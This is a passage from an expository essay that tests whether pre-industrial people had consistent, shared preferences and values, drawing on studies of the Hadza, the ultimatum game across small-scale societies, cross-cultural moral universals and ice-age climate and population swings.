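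Other psychologists doubt that the puzzle reveals a mechanism for catching cheats. Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people check whichever cards seem relevant after understanding the sentence. A rule about what someone must do draws attention to the person who fails to do it, whereas a statement about butterflies draws attention to green butterflies and red flowers. In one of their experiments, the same rule produced either pattern of choices, depending on how they led people to understand it. Sperber and Girotto (2002) conclude in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* that researchers have greatly overestimated the puzzle's value for studying inference. Sugiyama and colleagues cite contrary evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while sparing reasoning about very similar rules. Psychologists had 16 theories of the task half a century after Wason's first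 experiments.

The Shiwiar results support the equilibrium claim less than they might seem to, whichever theory is right. They suggest that very different people share an ability to spot rule-breakers. If abundance had weakened this ability, the Harvard students should have done worse than the Shiwiar, but the two groups did about equally well. Living closer to ancestral conditions also didn't make the Shiwiar good at the butterfly rule. And people can be good at catching cheats without agreeing on what counts as cheating. The Shiwiar could spot violations of a rule about nuts and tattoos that they had never heard before and had no reason to approve of.

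### Risk and need

People's choices about risk can reverse when only the wording changes. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under another, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. About 80% of people chose the gamble. When other people were told that the first programme would save 200 people and the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, about 70% chose the certain option.

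Evolutionary psychologists explain this by need, as they do the juncos' switch to the variable feeder when hungry. When people in experiments are told how much they need, they also take the safe option if it provides enough and gamble if it doesn't. On this account, hearing that 400 people will die makes people feel that saving 200 isn't enough, so they gamble.

That may explain each choice, but the two choices are still inconsistent with each other. Hunger is a real change in a bird's condition, whereas the number of lives worth saving is the same under either description. The effect also doesn't seem to require modern life. A hunter might have persuaded people to take a risk by warning that the camp would otherwise lose two thirds of its meat, even if they would have refused the same risk when promised that they would keep a third.

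### The endowment effect among the Hadza

A more direct test of the equilibrium claim compares people whose ways of life differ. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, looked for the endowment effect, the reluctance to trade that the capuchins showed, among the Hadza of Tanzania. In the standard experiment, researchers give each person either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About half should have the item they like less and want to trade, but in a classic version only about 10% did.

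The Hadza live in camps of about 30 people around Lake Eyasi and move every four to six weeks. By 2010, the year of the experiment, 10 to 20 cars of tourists a week visited the area near the village of Mangola in the high season, up from about one a week in 1995. Hadza there sold bows and arrows to tourists and bought food and alcohol in the village. Tourists seldom reached camps elsewhere around the lake, which could take days of off-road driving to find.

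Apicella tested 91 adults in eight camps. Of these adults, 46 lived near Mangola and 45 lived in the more isolated areas. In one trial, each person received a packet of biscuits and could exchange it for another packet. In the other trial, they could do the same with a cigarette lighter. The isolated Hadza traded 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, while those near Mangola traded 25% of the time.

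This is some of the best evidence for the equilibrium claim. A bias that economists regard as a basic departure from rational choice seems to be absent among people who rarely use markets, but present among their relatives who have begun to use them. The two groups have nearly the same genes and culture, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing the Hadza with American students. The finding also counts against Friedman's evolutionary explanation of the bias, because if he were right, the isolated Hadza should show it too.

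Apicella and colleagues considered whether people who were attached to their possessions had moved to Mangola. Since the isolated Hadza showed no bias, nearly everyone with the bias would have had to move for this to explain the difference. Only 3.8% of the social ties among people in the camps east and west of the lake linked the two sides, which suggests that few people move between them. But exposure wasn't randomly assigned. Tourists went where there were roads, and any other difference between the camps near Mangola and the isolated ones could have affected the result. The comparison also involves only a few camps, so one unusual camp could change the result considerably.

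The averages conceal some variation. Sometimes Apicella handed over the item before offering a trade, and sometimes she tossed a coin to assign it and left both items on the ground until the person chose. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, give the results separately:

| Item and procedure | Isolated Hadza who traded | Hadza near Mangola who traded |
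|---|---|---|
| Lighter, handed over | 62% | 33% |
| Lighter, coin toss | 31% | 18% |
| Biscuits, handed over | 55% | 21% |
| Biscuits, coin toss | 56% | 27% |

The isolated Hadza traded more often than those near Mangola in every row, but their rate in the second row was only 31%, close to the rates near Mangola. Only 16 of them were in that row, so the low figure may be due to chance. Even so, the evidence that they lack the bias entirely is weaker than their overall rate of 53% suggests.

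Another difficulty is that participants may not have cared which item they got. The packets differed only in fruit flavour, which the Hadza probably couldn't tell from the wrappers, and the lighters differed in colour. Someone who prefers the pink packet and gets the blue one should trade, but someone who doesn't care can keep it or trade it without being inconsistent. If most people were indifferent, the 50% benchmark doesn't apply, and the experiment may have measured how people respond when a visitor offers a swap. Hadza near Mangola deal with visitors all the time and may have learned to respond differently to such offers. A group average near 50% could also come from a mix of people who always keep what they have and people who always swap.

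Sharing is another possible explanation. Hadza divide the food they bring to camp almost equally, and anyone with two knives can expect others to ask for one. Apicella and colleagues compare this to a tax of nearly 100%. People have less reason to become attached to things they will soon have to give away. The capuchins' refusal to trade one treat for another fits this explanation if humans and monkeys inherited the bias and forager customs suppress it. In that case, the isolated Hadza choose consistently because of a social norm, and a band with different norms might not. But the capuchins may instead have acquired the bias in the laboratory, where experimenters had trained them to trade.

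Markets don't always produce the bias either. An earlier study found no endowment effect among experienced traders of sports cards, so the bias may appear when people first learn about ownership and prices, then disappear once they have traded a lot. Apicella and colleagues also say they can't tell whether buying and selling caused the difference, since people near Mangola also encountered new goods, paid work and Westerners. People without this bias could still have circular preferences about other things.

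The same way of life complicates any test of patience. Suppose a Hadza woman prefers one packet of biscuits today to two next month. She is impatient but not inconsistent, since her camp may have moved by then and others may claim the second packet. She would be inconsistent if she preferred two packets in nine weeks to one in eight, and then, with nothing else changed, took the single packet when the eighth week arrived. A single choice between now and later can't show such a reversal.

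### Good design and good reasoning

Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that even if every apparent bias was useful in ancestral conditions, this wouldn't show that the people who had it were rational. They describe a "locus shift", in which writers notice that a habit of thought is well designed and give the credit to the person who has it. Nobody praises a spider for the geometry of its web or a person for having a well-designed immune system. In the same way, they say, a person deserves credit for a successful rule of thumb only if she has some grasp of her goal and why the rule should work.

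Their objection applies most clearly to what Haselton and colleagues call error management. Suppose one in every hundred rustles in the grass is a lion. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a lion does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. Over a hundred rustles, someone who always runs loses 100 units and someone who never runs loses the equivalent of 1,000. Selection will favour running every time, even though 99 of those escapes are unnecessary.

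Two people might run from rustling grass equally often, but for different reasons. One thinks a lion is unlikely but runs to be safe, as a driver fastens a seat belt without expecting to crash. The other is convinced that every rustle is a lion. Boudry and colleagues would call only the first rational, although both survive. If each has one good arrow left, the second may waste it by shooting into empty grass. A false belief that improves one decision can therefore make another worse, even in the environment where it evolved.

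Boudry and colleagues accept some defences of human reasoning. One concerns a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But people may take "likely" to mean "plausible", or assume that the description of Linda must be there for a reason. When researchers clear up these ambiguities, far fewer people make the mistake, though it sometimes persists. Another defence concerns doctors who ignore how rare a disease is in the population. Their patients usually come to them because they feel ill, so the rate in the general population may not be the right one to use. When people in an experiment drew names from an urn, which made it obvious that the selection was random, they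 did take the overall rate into account.

These defences succeed because people were answering a sensible question, even if it wasn't the one the researchers intended. But the defences compare the laboratory with ordinary life today, so they give no reason to think that foragers understood one another better than modern people do, or that anyone's reasoning has declined since foraging times.

*Ending the Rationality Wars* argues that much of the dispute between evolutionary psychologists and those who study biases is rhetorical, because evolutionary psychologists don't challenge the other side's best-supported findings. Both sides can accept that people reason badly with percentages and better with counts, yet disagree about whether someone who misuses a good rule is irrational. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result is "overdue" because it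 hasn't come up recently, by pointing out that many natural events do work that way. After five days of rain, a change in the weather may well be due. He writes that in a world without casinos, the gambler's fallacy would rarely be a fallacy. Boudry and colleagues answer that it is still a fallacy in a world with casinos, at least for a gambler who has the evidence to know better.

Games of chance can exist without casinos, however. Hadza men gamble for arrows, and a player who believed that a win was overdue could lose arrows because of it. If the game pieces were uneven, a run of one result would be a reason to expect more of the same, so his belief would mislead him.

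The equilibrium claim doesn't require foragers to have understood their own habits, because economic rationality concerns only what people choose, and people can choose consistently without knowing why. But if foragers' choices were consistent because their habits suited their circumstances, the consistency would have lasted only while circumstances stayed within the usual range. A forager might use the same rule to judge the weather and to gamble, and judge the weather well but lose his arrows.

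## How far values are shared across small-scale societies

Shiwiar villagers and Harvard students are about equally good at detecting people who break a rule, but they might not choose the same rules. If the equilibrium claim is right about convergence, people who live by foraging, herding or subsistence farming should largely agree about matters such as how to divide food and whom to blame, and should agree more than people in rich countries do. They must agree with their neighbours as well as with other societies, since two villages can have the same average opinion even if the people within each disagree.

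### Dividing a sum of money

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had the Machiguenga, who garden and hunt in the Peruvian Amazon, play the ultimatum game for money. In this game the first player offers the second a share of a sum, and the second either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible. University students around the world offer 40 to 45% on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. The Machiguenga offered 26% on average and refused only one offer out of 21.

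To find out whether the Machiguenga were an oddity, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, compared 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies. The players didn't know whom they were playing with, and the sum was worth at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about 25% to about 57%. The highest came from Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, where people divided packs of cigarettes because money would have looked like gambling. Some of the other results were:

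| Society | Main way of life | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
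| Quichua (Ecuador) | Gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 |

In none of the 15 societies did people generally make the tiny offers that pure self-interest predicts, but the societies otherwise had little in common. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were for 30% or less, and everyone accepted them, whereas the Hadza refused nine of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. In their villages, accepting a gift creates a debt, and the giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. People there may therefore be wary of a 60% offer that might seem kind elsewhere.

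A selfish player may still offer a lot in the ultimatum game for fear of a refusal, so offers don't directly reveal what people value. The Hadza offered roughly what would have earned them the most money, given how often other Hadza refused, while most other groups offered more than that. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse. Three societies played it, and the Orma gave 31%, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. The Orma and the Tsimane had made different offers in the ultimatum game but gave nearly the same share here, which suggests that they differed more in what they expected from others than in how generous they were.

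Players may also have treated the game like a situation they already knew. The Orma gave generously in a related game about contributing to a common fund, which they recognised as a *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school. People in Lamalera regularly divide whales among the crew, the sailmaker and many others by fixed rules. If players were following the local rule for the most familiar situation, the games measure norms more than deeper values. Norms still matter for the equilibrium claim, because they too would have to agree for the claim to cover everyone who lived before industrialisation.

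Henrich and colleagues could predict part of the variation. They ranked the societies by how much people gain from cooperating outside the family (*C*, from 1 to 7). They also averaged each society's ranks for market trade, settlement size and political complexity (*M*, from about 1 to 10). The best fit was:

*average offer = 0.261 + 0.021C + 0.012M*

The Quichua, with *C* = 1 and *M* = 2, should offer 31%, and Lamalera, with *C* = 7 and *M* = 9, should offer 52%. The two rankings account for 47% of the variation in average offers. The rankings are subjective because the fieldworkers made the original ones by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order. They also can't show what causes what. Within a society, people who worked for wages or grew crops for sale usually made about the same offers as people who didn't.

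Folklore offers similar evidence. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke compared the traditional stories of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone were more prominent in the stories of communities that traded with one another and used money. If trade helped cause these differences, people's values were changing with their economies long before industry.

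### Differences between neighbours

Differences between societies accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. The other 88% was among people of the same society. Some of that must be noise, since each person made a single decision in an unfamiliar game, but this much variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in a small community wants the same things. Across the whole sample, Henrich and colleagues found that age, sex, education and wealth did not help predict offers.

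Living in the same place doesn't guarantee agreement either. In Conambo, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, the Achuar and the Quichua live together and often intermarry, yet Achuar players offered 43% on average and Quichua players 25%. The researcher had paired players from the two groups at random, so both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The samples were small, with about 15 players in each group making offers. Still, the two groups followed different rules, as the two valleys in the stag hunt could, even though they shared a village and a set of partners. By contrast, the Au and the Gnau, who can't understand each other's languages, played almost identically.

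Hadza offers depended on the camp. In the four smaller camps, people offered 27% on average, and the most common offer was 20%. In the largest camp, three times the size of the next largest, the average was 40% and the most common offer was an equal split. Hadza move between camps often, so the difference probably doesn't come from lasting values. The same person may behave differently in a bigger camp.

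Hadza may agree about a rule without wanting to follow it. They share meat widely, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat home. Widespread sharing therefore doesn't show that everyone in camp values it.

The best evidence for agreement between neighbours comes from the common-fund game. Each player decides how much money to put into a fund or leave in it, and the researcher then increases the fund by half or doubles it and divides it equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. Among students at the University of Michigan, 33% gave nothing and 26% gave everything. Among the Aché, only about 2% gave nothing and 3% gave everything, and the Tsimane chose these extremes almost as rarely. Most people in these two societies seem to have had a similar idea of a proper contribution, whereas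 the students were divided. The rules differed slightly between sites, however, and the Machiguenga, who played by the same rules as the students, fit the pattern less well. None gave everything, but 38% gave nothing.

Tsimane also differ from one another in personality. Psychologists in industrial countries usually find that people's descriptions of themselves vary along five main dimensions, including extraversion and conscientiousness. When Michael Gurven and his colleagues gave Tsimane villagers a version of the standard questionnaire, they found two dimensions, which they called prosociality and industriousness. *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* reports that they checked these dimensions against people's ratings of their spouses.

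Finding two dimensions instead of five means that the Tsimane's traits go together differently; it doesn't show that they are more alike. A questionnaire can't detect a dimension of industriousness unless some people are more industrious than others. Perhaps a village where nearly everyone gardens, fishes and hunts rewards fewer combinations of traits than a city does, which would fit Manheim's view that abundance lets people diverge. Personality isn't the same as values, but if some villagers work harder than others, they will probably disagree about how much food those who work less deserve.

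### Seven kinds of cooperation

The strongest case for shared values comes from anthropologists' written reports. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory identifies several such problems. For example, two people who want the same piece of land can avoid a fight if both accept that it belongs to whoever had it first, so respect for property solves their problem. Because the same problems arise wherever people live together, the theory predicts that seven kinds of behaviour will count as good in every society: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

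To test this, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' reports, and chose 60 societies that represent the world's main regions. At least one trained anthropologist had lived in each society for more than a year and knew the language. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the theory, checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant, and the three then settled their differences.

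Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception was a report that people on Chuuk, in Micronesia, admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk reported that people there approve of respecting property.

Curry and colleagues looked at 60 societies and found none that condemned any of the seven moral rules. This is impressive agreement, and it counts against the claim, made by philosophers since John Locke, that every moral rule is despised somewhere. They also cite an earlier survey of ten foraging societies, chosen because their way of life resembles that of people in the Pleistocene. All ten approved of helping kin.

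Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness, and used a computer to measure how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, 256 societies |
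|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 80% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 90% |
| Returning favours | 72% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 78% |

A society may hold a value that its written record doesn't mention. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about. Fairness was rare partly because they counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, not praise for sharing in general. Still, only nine societies had any evidence on fairness. If one society in five condemned this kind of division, nine societies picked at random would all approve of it about 13% of the time.

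The word counts add less than the larger number of societies suggests. When Alfano and colleagues tested their method on paragraphs that people had already read, it identified 579 as about family values, although the readers had found only 138, and 469 of the 579 were mistakes. Counting words also can't distinguish approval from disapproval. According to one passage the search found, the !Kung attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of honour or brave masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases show one value competing with another, but the passage seems to describe people who don't admire bravery in battle at all. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built a newer word list from passages that members of the public had labelled. It may prove more accurate, but it can't add anything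 that the anthropologists failed to record.

A search for seven values will also miss disagreement about anything else. The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people everywhere have strong moral views about sex and about how to treat the dead, and he doubts that cooperation explains them. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes a method that doesn't fix the categories beforehand. Its researchers started from lists of acts that were supposed to bring divine punishment, including lists from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel, and had AI models sort the acts into categories. They doubt that existing theories cover everything that non-Western societies treat as moral.

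### Agreeing on a value but not on its rank

The seven categories are so broad that societies with opposite rules can fit the same one. Curry and colleagues counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise as "returning favours". They counted following local customs as helping the group, whatever the customs were. A fair division could be equal or could give more to those who had done more work.

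People who agree that fairness is good can still disagree about what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in a comment on the theory, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their joint earnings. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Hunters could have disagreed in the same way about how to divide a carcass.

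Broad categories can obscure large differences between societies, such as those over revenge. Curry and colleagues cite a survey of 168 societies in which 90 regarded it as legitimate for a family to avenge a wrong, and 38 of those regarded it as a duty. The other 78 apparently rejected the practice.

Even when two societies share a value in the same form, they may rank it differently against others. Suppose a woman learns that her brother has stolen a neighbour's goat. She and everyone else in her village believe in helping family and respecting property, but she can't work out from those beliefs alone whether to expose him. Seven values can conflict in 21 pairs, so two societies could share all seven and still give opposite answers to 21 kinds of question.

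Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how societies ranked values. Their impression was that some societies put family before the group while others put the group first, and that societies also differed on whether the duty of revenge overrode harmony. Confucian thinkers also disagreed about how far loyalty to family should go. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas his later follower Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father.

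One person can also hold two values that conflict. In the Montenegrin tribes that Alfano and colleagues mention, people outside a feud badly wanted it to end, but they also deeply respected a clan that kept killing to preserve its honour. Feuds were common in these tribes, and this conflict resembles the one Alexander finds within his own morality.

There is also some evidence of agreement about rank. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues describe a survey in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on which antisocial acts were more serious and how severely to punish them. But these were all large states with courts and written laws. Agreeing that one crime is worse than another is also easier than agreeing on what to do when two duties conflict.

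### Intentions and blame

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people in different societies judge harming someone on purpose to be worse than doing so by accident, which might seem the moral principle people are most likely to share. The study included 322 people from eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. Participants heard short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

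Overall, the odds of a rating one step harsher were five times as high for an intentional act as for an accidental one. For example, if an accident had a one-in-three chance of the harsher rating, the same act done on purpose would have a 71% chance. Intention mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, and least for the food taboo, where it multiplied them by 1.5.

Intent affected people's moral judgments most in the two Western samples. It had no overall effect among the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Among the Hadza, it had little or no effect when the act was theft or poisoning. People in Los Angeles judged someone who had poisoned a well by accident far less harshly than someone who had done it deliberately, whereas the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans judged the two about equally.

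People in all ten societies were more lenient towards someone who struck an attacker in self-defence, or who hit a person to get at a bucket and put out a fire. People accepted insanity and honest mistakes as excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it would toughen the person up. People in all ten societies therefore seem to agree that having different moral beliefs is no excuse, which would tend to make any moral disagreement more bitter.

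Critics accept the variation but doubt that it is fundamental. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* points out that taking intentions into account can be universal even if people do it differently in different places. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes people in Madagascar who say that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. These people understand that the couple didn't mean to do wrong, but they seem to ignore intention because they are thinking about what incest does to society as well as about blame. Villagers asked about a poisoned well may likewise have been thinking mostly about the damage to the water supply.

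This could mean everyone shares the same concepts of blame and harm. But people who share these concepts can still disagree about how to treat a man who poisoned a well by accident, and someone looking for a common standard would need to resolve that disagreement.

### Whom the rules protect

Moral rules also differ in whom they cover. Curry and colleagues told their readers to define respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Who could own things, and what they could own, varied considerably across their sources, and in some places people could own other people. A society that punished the theft of slaves and one that had no slaves would therefore both count as respecting property.

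Alfano and colleagues found several peoples who admired theft from outsiders. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, when young men stole from another village's gardens, their relatives thought it a good joke and proof of courage. The victims presumably had the same rule, so they disapproved of the theft but would have admired their own sons for stealing from outsiders.

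Loyalty weakens with distance in a similar way. In surveys that Curry and colleagues cite, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local leaders approved of it. This tendency is widely shared, but it leads people in different places to disagree about the same act.

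### Whether modern people disagree more

Industrial societies appear to be more alike in these experiments than small-scale societies are. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo make similar offers in the ultimatum game, while average offers in the 15 small-scale societies differ by more than 30 percentage points. Students are an unusually uniform group, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but Henrich and colleagues report that other adults in rich countries play much as students do. In the study of intentions, the two Western samples gave similar answers, although one came from a huge city and the other from a village. Answers varied more among the small-scale societies.

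Larger surveys of modern populations also find a shared pattern with differences of degree. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports an analysis of 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People everywhere ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same way, but the strength of their preferences varied considerably between countries. Small-scale societies also differ in their answers to such dilemmas. The gardeners in Nicaragua described in *Small-scale utilitarianism* were unusually willing to accept the sacrifice.

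Modern countries differ on some values. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), concern for purity varied most between cultures in one large study, and was higher in less Western and less industrial societies. Within the samples, women cared more about equality and purity, and men more about loyalty, authority and rewarding people in proportion to their contributions.

The Global Preferences Survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust and readiness to return favours and injuries. It found Swedes patient and Egyptians impatient, but preferences varied more within countries than between them. Similarly, when people in small-scale societies played the ultimatum game, the society a player belonged to explained only about an eighth of the variation in offers. The survey and the game measure different things, so comparing their results can't show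 which populations are more divided. But neither result suggests that small communities are free of disagreement. The common-fund game is the only one of these experiments in which people in some small-scale societies clearly agreed more than modern students did.

Defenders of the equilibrium claim could object that societies on different continents live in different environments, so their values should differ even at equilibrium. This is reasonable, and Dearnaley expects some such variation. But accepting it means giving up the idea of a single set of ancestral values, and it can't explain why the Achuar and the Quichua differ in the same village. Defenders could also point out that few of the people in these studies live mainly by foraging. However, scarcity tends to hide differences in values, so the differences found among poor people are harder to dismiss than agreement would be.

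The agreement that does exist hasn't disappeared with abundance. The 60 societies in which Curry and colleagues found their seven values include the Mbuti foragers of central Africa and the Andaman Islanders, as well as Koreans, Serbs and Highland Scots. Modern people still praise those who help their families and keep their bargains. They argue about which duty comes first, how far it extends and who is entitled to its protection, as people in small-scale societies do.

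## Whether humans were ever in equilibrium with their environment

If small-scale societies disagree because each one suits its own surroundings, those surroundings must have stayed much the same long enough for people to adapt to them. Natural selection can take thousands of years to remove a slightly harmful inherited habit. Customs can change within a few generations, so an environment might stay stable long enough for customs to adapt to it but not for genes to do so.

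### The climate of the ice ages

Over the last million years, glaciers have grown and shrunk in a cycle of about 96,000 years, slow enough for people to adjust, but the climate changed much faster within each ice age. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, cite sediment from the sea floor off California. Between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, water temperatures there swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age. A swing could last centuries or millennia, but it often began and ended abruptly, with spikes of warmth or cold lasting only a decade or two. Ice from Greenland, pollen from southern Italy and sediments from the Arabian Sea show similar swings.

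The climate could therefore change substantially within a person's lifetime. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods, droughts and windstorms that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Plants and animals couldn't shift their ranges fast enough to keep up with the climate, so the mix of species in any one place never stabilized.

Richerson and colleagues use these swings to explain why nobody farmed during the last ice age. People need many generations to work out a balanced diet based on plants and reorganise their work around it, but a plant that looked promising for a decade or two would then have failed for years in a row. Gathering many species was safer. Californian foragers, for example, turned to less popular acorns when the best kinds failed. The explanation works only if climate changed faster than customs could follow. If it did, genes were even less able to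 keep up, and there was no long period of balance of the kind the forager baseline depends on.

Rick Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, draws a more general conclusion from the unstable climate. In his theory of "variability selection", the traits that spread among human ancestors were those that helped them cope with change, not those that suited any single habitat. People would then have inherited mostly flexible rules, like the one in Robson and Robalino's model that makes people cautious in some conditions and bold in others. Richerson and Boyd, in *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, complain that arguments of this type lack an exact account of how a fluctuating climate produced human anatomy and thought.

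A defender of the equilibrium claim could note that the most detailed records come from Greenland, while Dearnaley's original human environment was in Africa. There is also evidence of rapid swings in southern Africa and the tropics, but Richerson and colleagues have to assume that the fastest changes there were about as large as in the north.

A better defence is that temperature affects some preferences more than others. Infants needed milk and protection in cold decades as well as warm ones, and hunters always had to divide the meat. If each trait has its own environment of evolutionary adaptedness, as Tooby and Cosmides say, the environment for a mother's attachment to her baby may have been steady throughout the Pleistocene. But the environment for preferences about where to camp, which plants to rely on or how much food to store can't have been steady.

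The climate of the pre-industrial baseline was much steadier, but people's way of life kept changing. In a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, the Natufians of the Levant lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for more than a thousand years, they returned to moving around and hunting. Farming began there only after the climate became warm and stable about 11,600 years ago. From then on, groups that got more food from the same land outnumbered their neighbours and displaced them. Richerson and colleagues write that foragers in the Holocene reached local equilibria that sometimes lasted for thousands of years, but that more intensive ways of life almost always replaced them. A stable climate thus helped to bring about farming, cities and states, which changed people's social environment more than any cold spell had.

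### Booms and crashes

A population in balance with its food supply should stay about the same size, but the forager populations anthropologists have studied don't. Those in one sample grew by an average of 1.1% a year. At 1% a year, a group of 100 people would pass 7.5 billion in less than two thousand years. The forager population paradox is that studied foragers multiply this fast, yet the world's population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 7,000 and 500 years ago, and must have grown even more slowly before farming.

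Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, tested what could stop population growth in ten small-scale populations. Average births per woman would have to fall from 6.0 to 3.8, but only seven of 75 societies without modern birth control averaged fewer than four. Alternatively, life expectancy at birth would have to fall from 35 years to 21, lower than in any known human population. Ordinary good and bad years could stop growth only if births and deaths varied at least 12 times as much as they do between these populations, and more than 20 times as much for most of the ten.

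Disasters could also stop growth, but only if they were frequent. The table shows how often they would have to strike an average group of foragers, first at the birth and death rates anthropologists have recorded, and then if women had about five children and everyone's yearly risk of death was 20% higher.

| Deaths in a disaster year | At recorded rates | With fewer births and more deaths |
|---|---|---|
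| 3 times as many children, 10 times as many adults | Every 10 years | Every 60 years |
| 5 times as many children, 20 times as many adults | Every 21 years | Every 120 years |

Gurven and Davison think the most likely explanation combines somewhat fewer births or more deaths than today with a disaster every few generations. They reach this conclusion mainly by ruling out the alternatives. Records and living memory cover about a century for the Hadza, the Ache and the Tsimane, and include no disasters that large or frequent. In Amazonia, 117 epidemics after contact with outsiders killed about 30% of people on average, which is close to the worst disasters in the model, but those diseases were new to the region. War or famine may have been worse in the past. The forager populations in the sample may also have been growing unusually fast because colonial governments had reduced fighting.

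Archaeology provides more direct evidence of past declines. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024) covers 30,000 years and regions from the Arctic to the tropics. It uses more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates, on the principle that fewer people leave fewer remains to date. According to Bournemouth University (2024), the median downturn lasted 98 years, and many lasted hundreds of years. Many people must therefore have spent their whole lives in a shrinking population. Farmers and herders suffered declines more often than other people but generally recovered better. These declines were slower than the crashes in Gurven and Davison's model, but they still don't look like equilibrium.

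Population crashes could also weaken Manheim's argument that scarcity kept people's values simple, depending on how often they happened. A population that loses half its members and then grows by 1% a year needs about 70 years to recover. If such crashes came every 60 years, people would usually have had land to spare, but if they came every 300 years, most people would have lived when the land was full, as Manheim's argument requires. Richerson and colleagues believe that populations filled the available land quickly. Gurven and Davison's model doesn't include a limit on food, so it can't show how often the land was full.

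Gurven and Davison also speculate, without testing the idea, that repeated crashes helped to diversify human preferences, including those about risk and delay. If they are right, ancestral conditions made people's preferences differ, contrary to the equilibrium claim.

### A possible bottleneck

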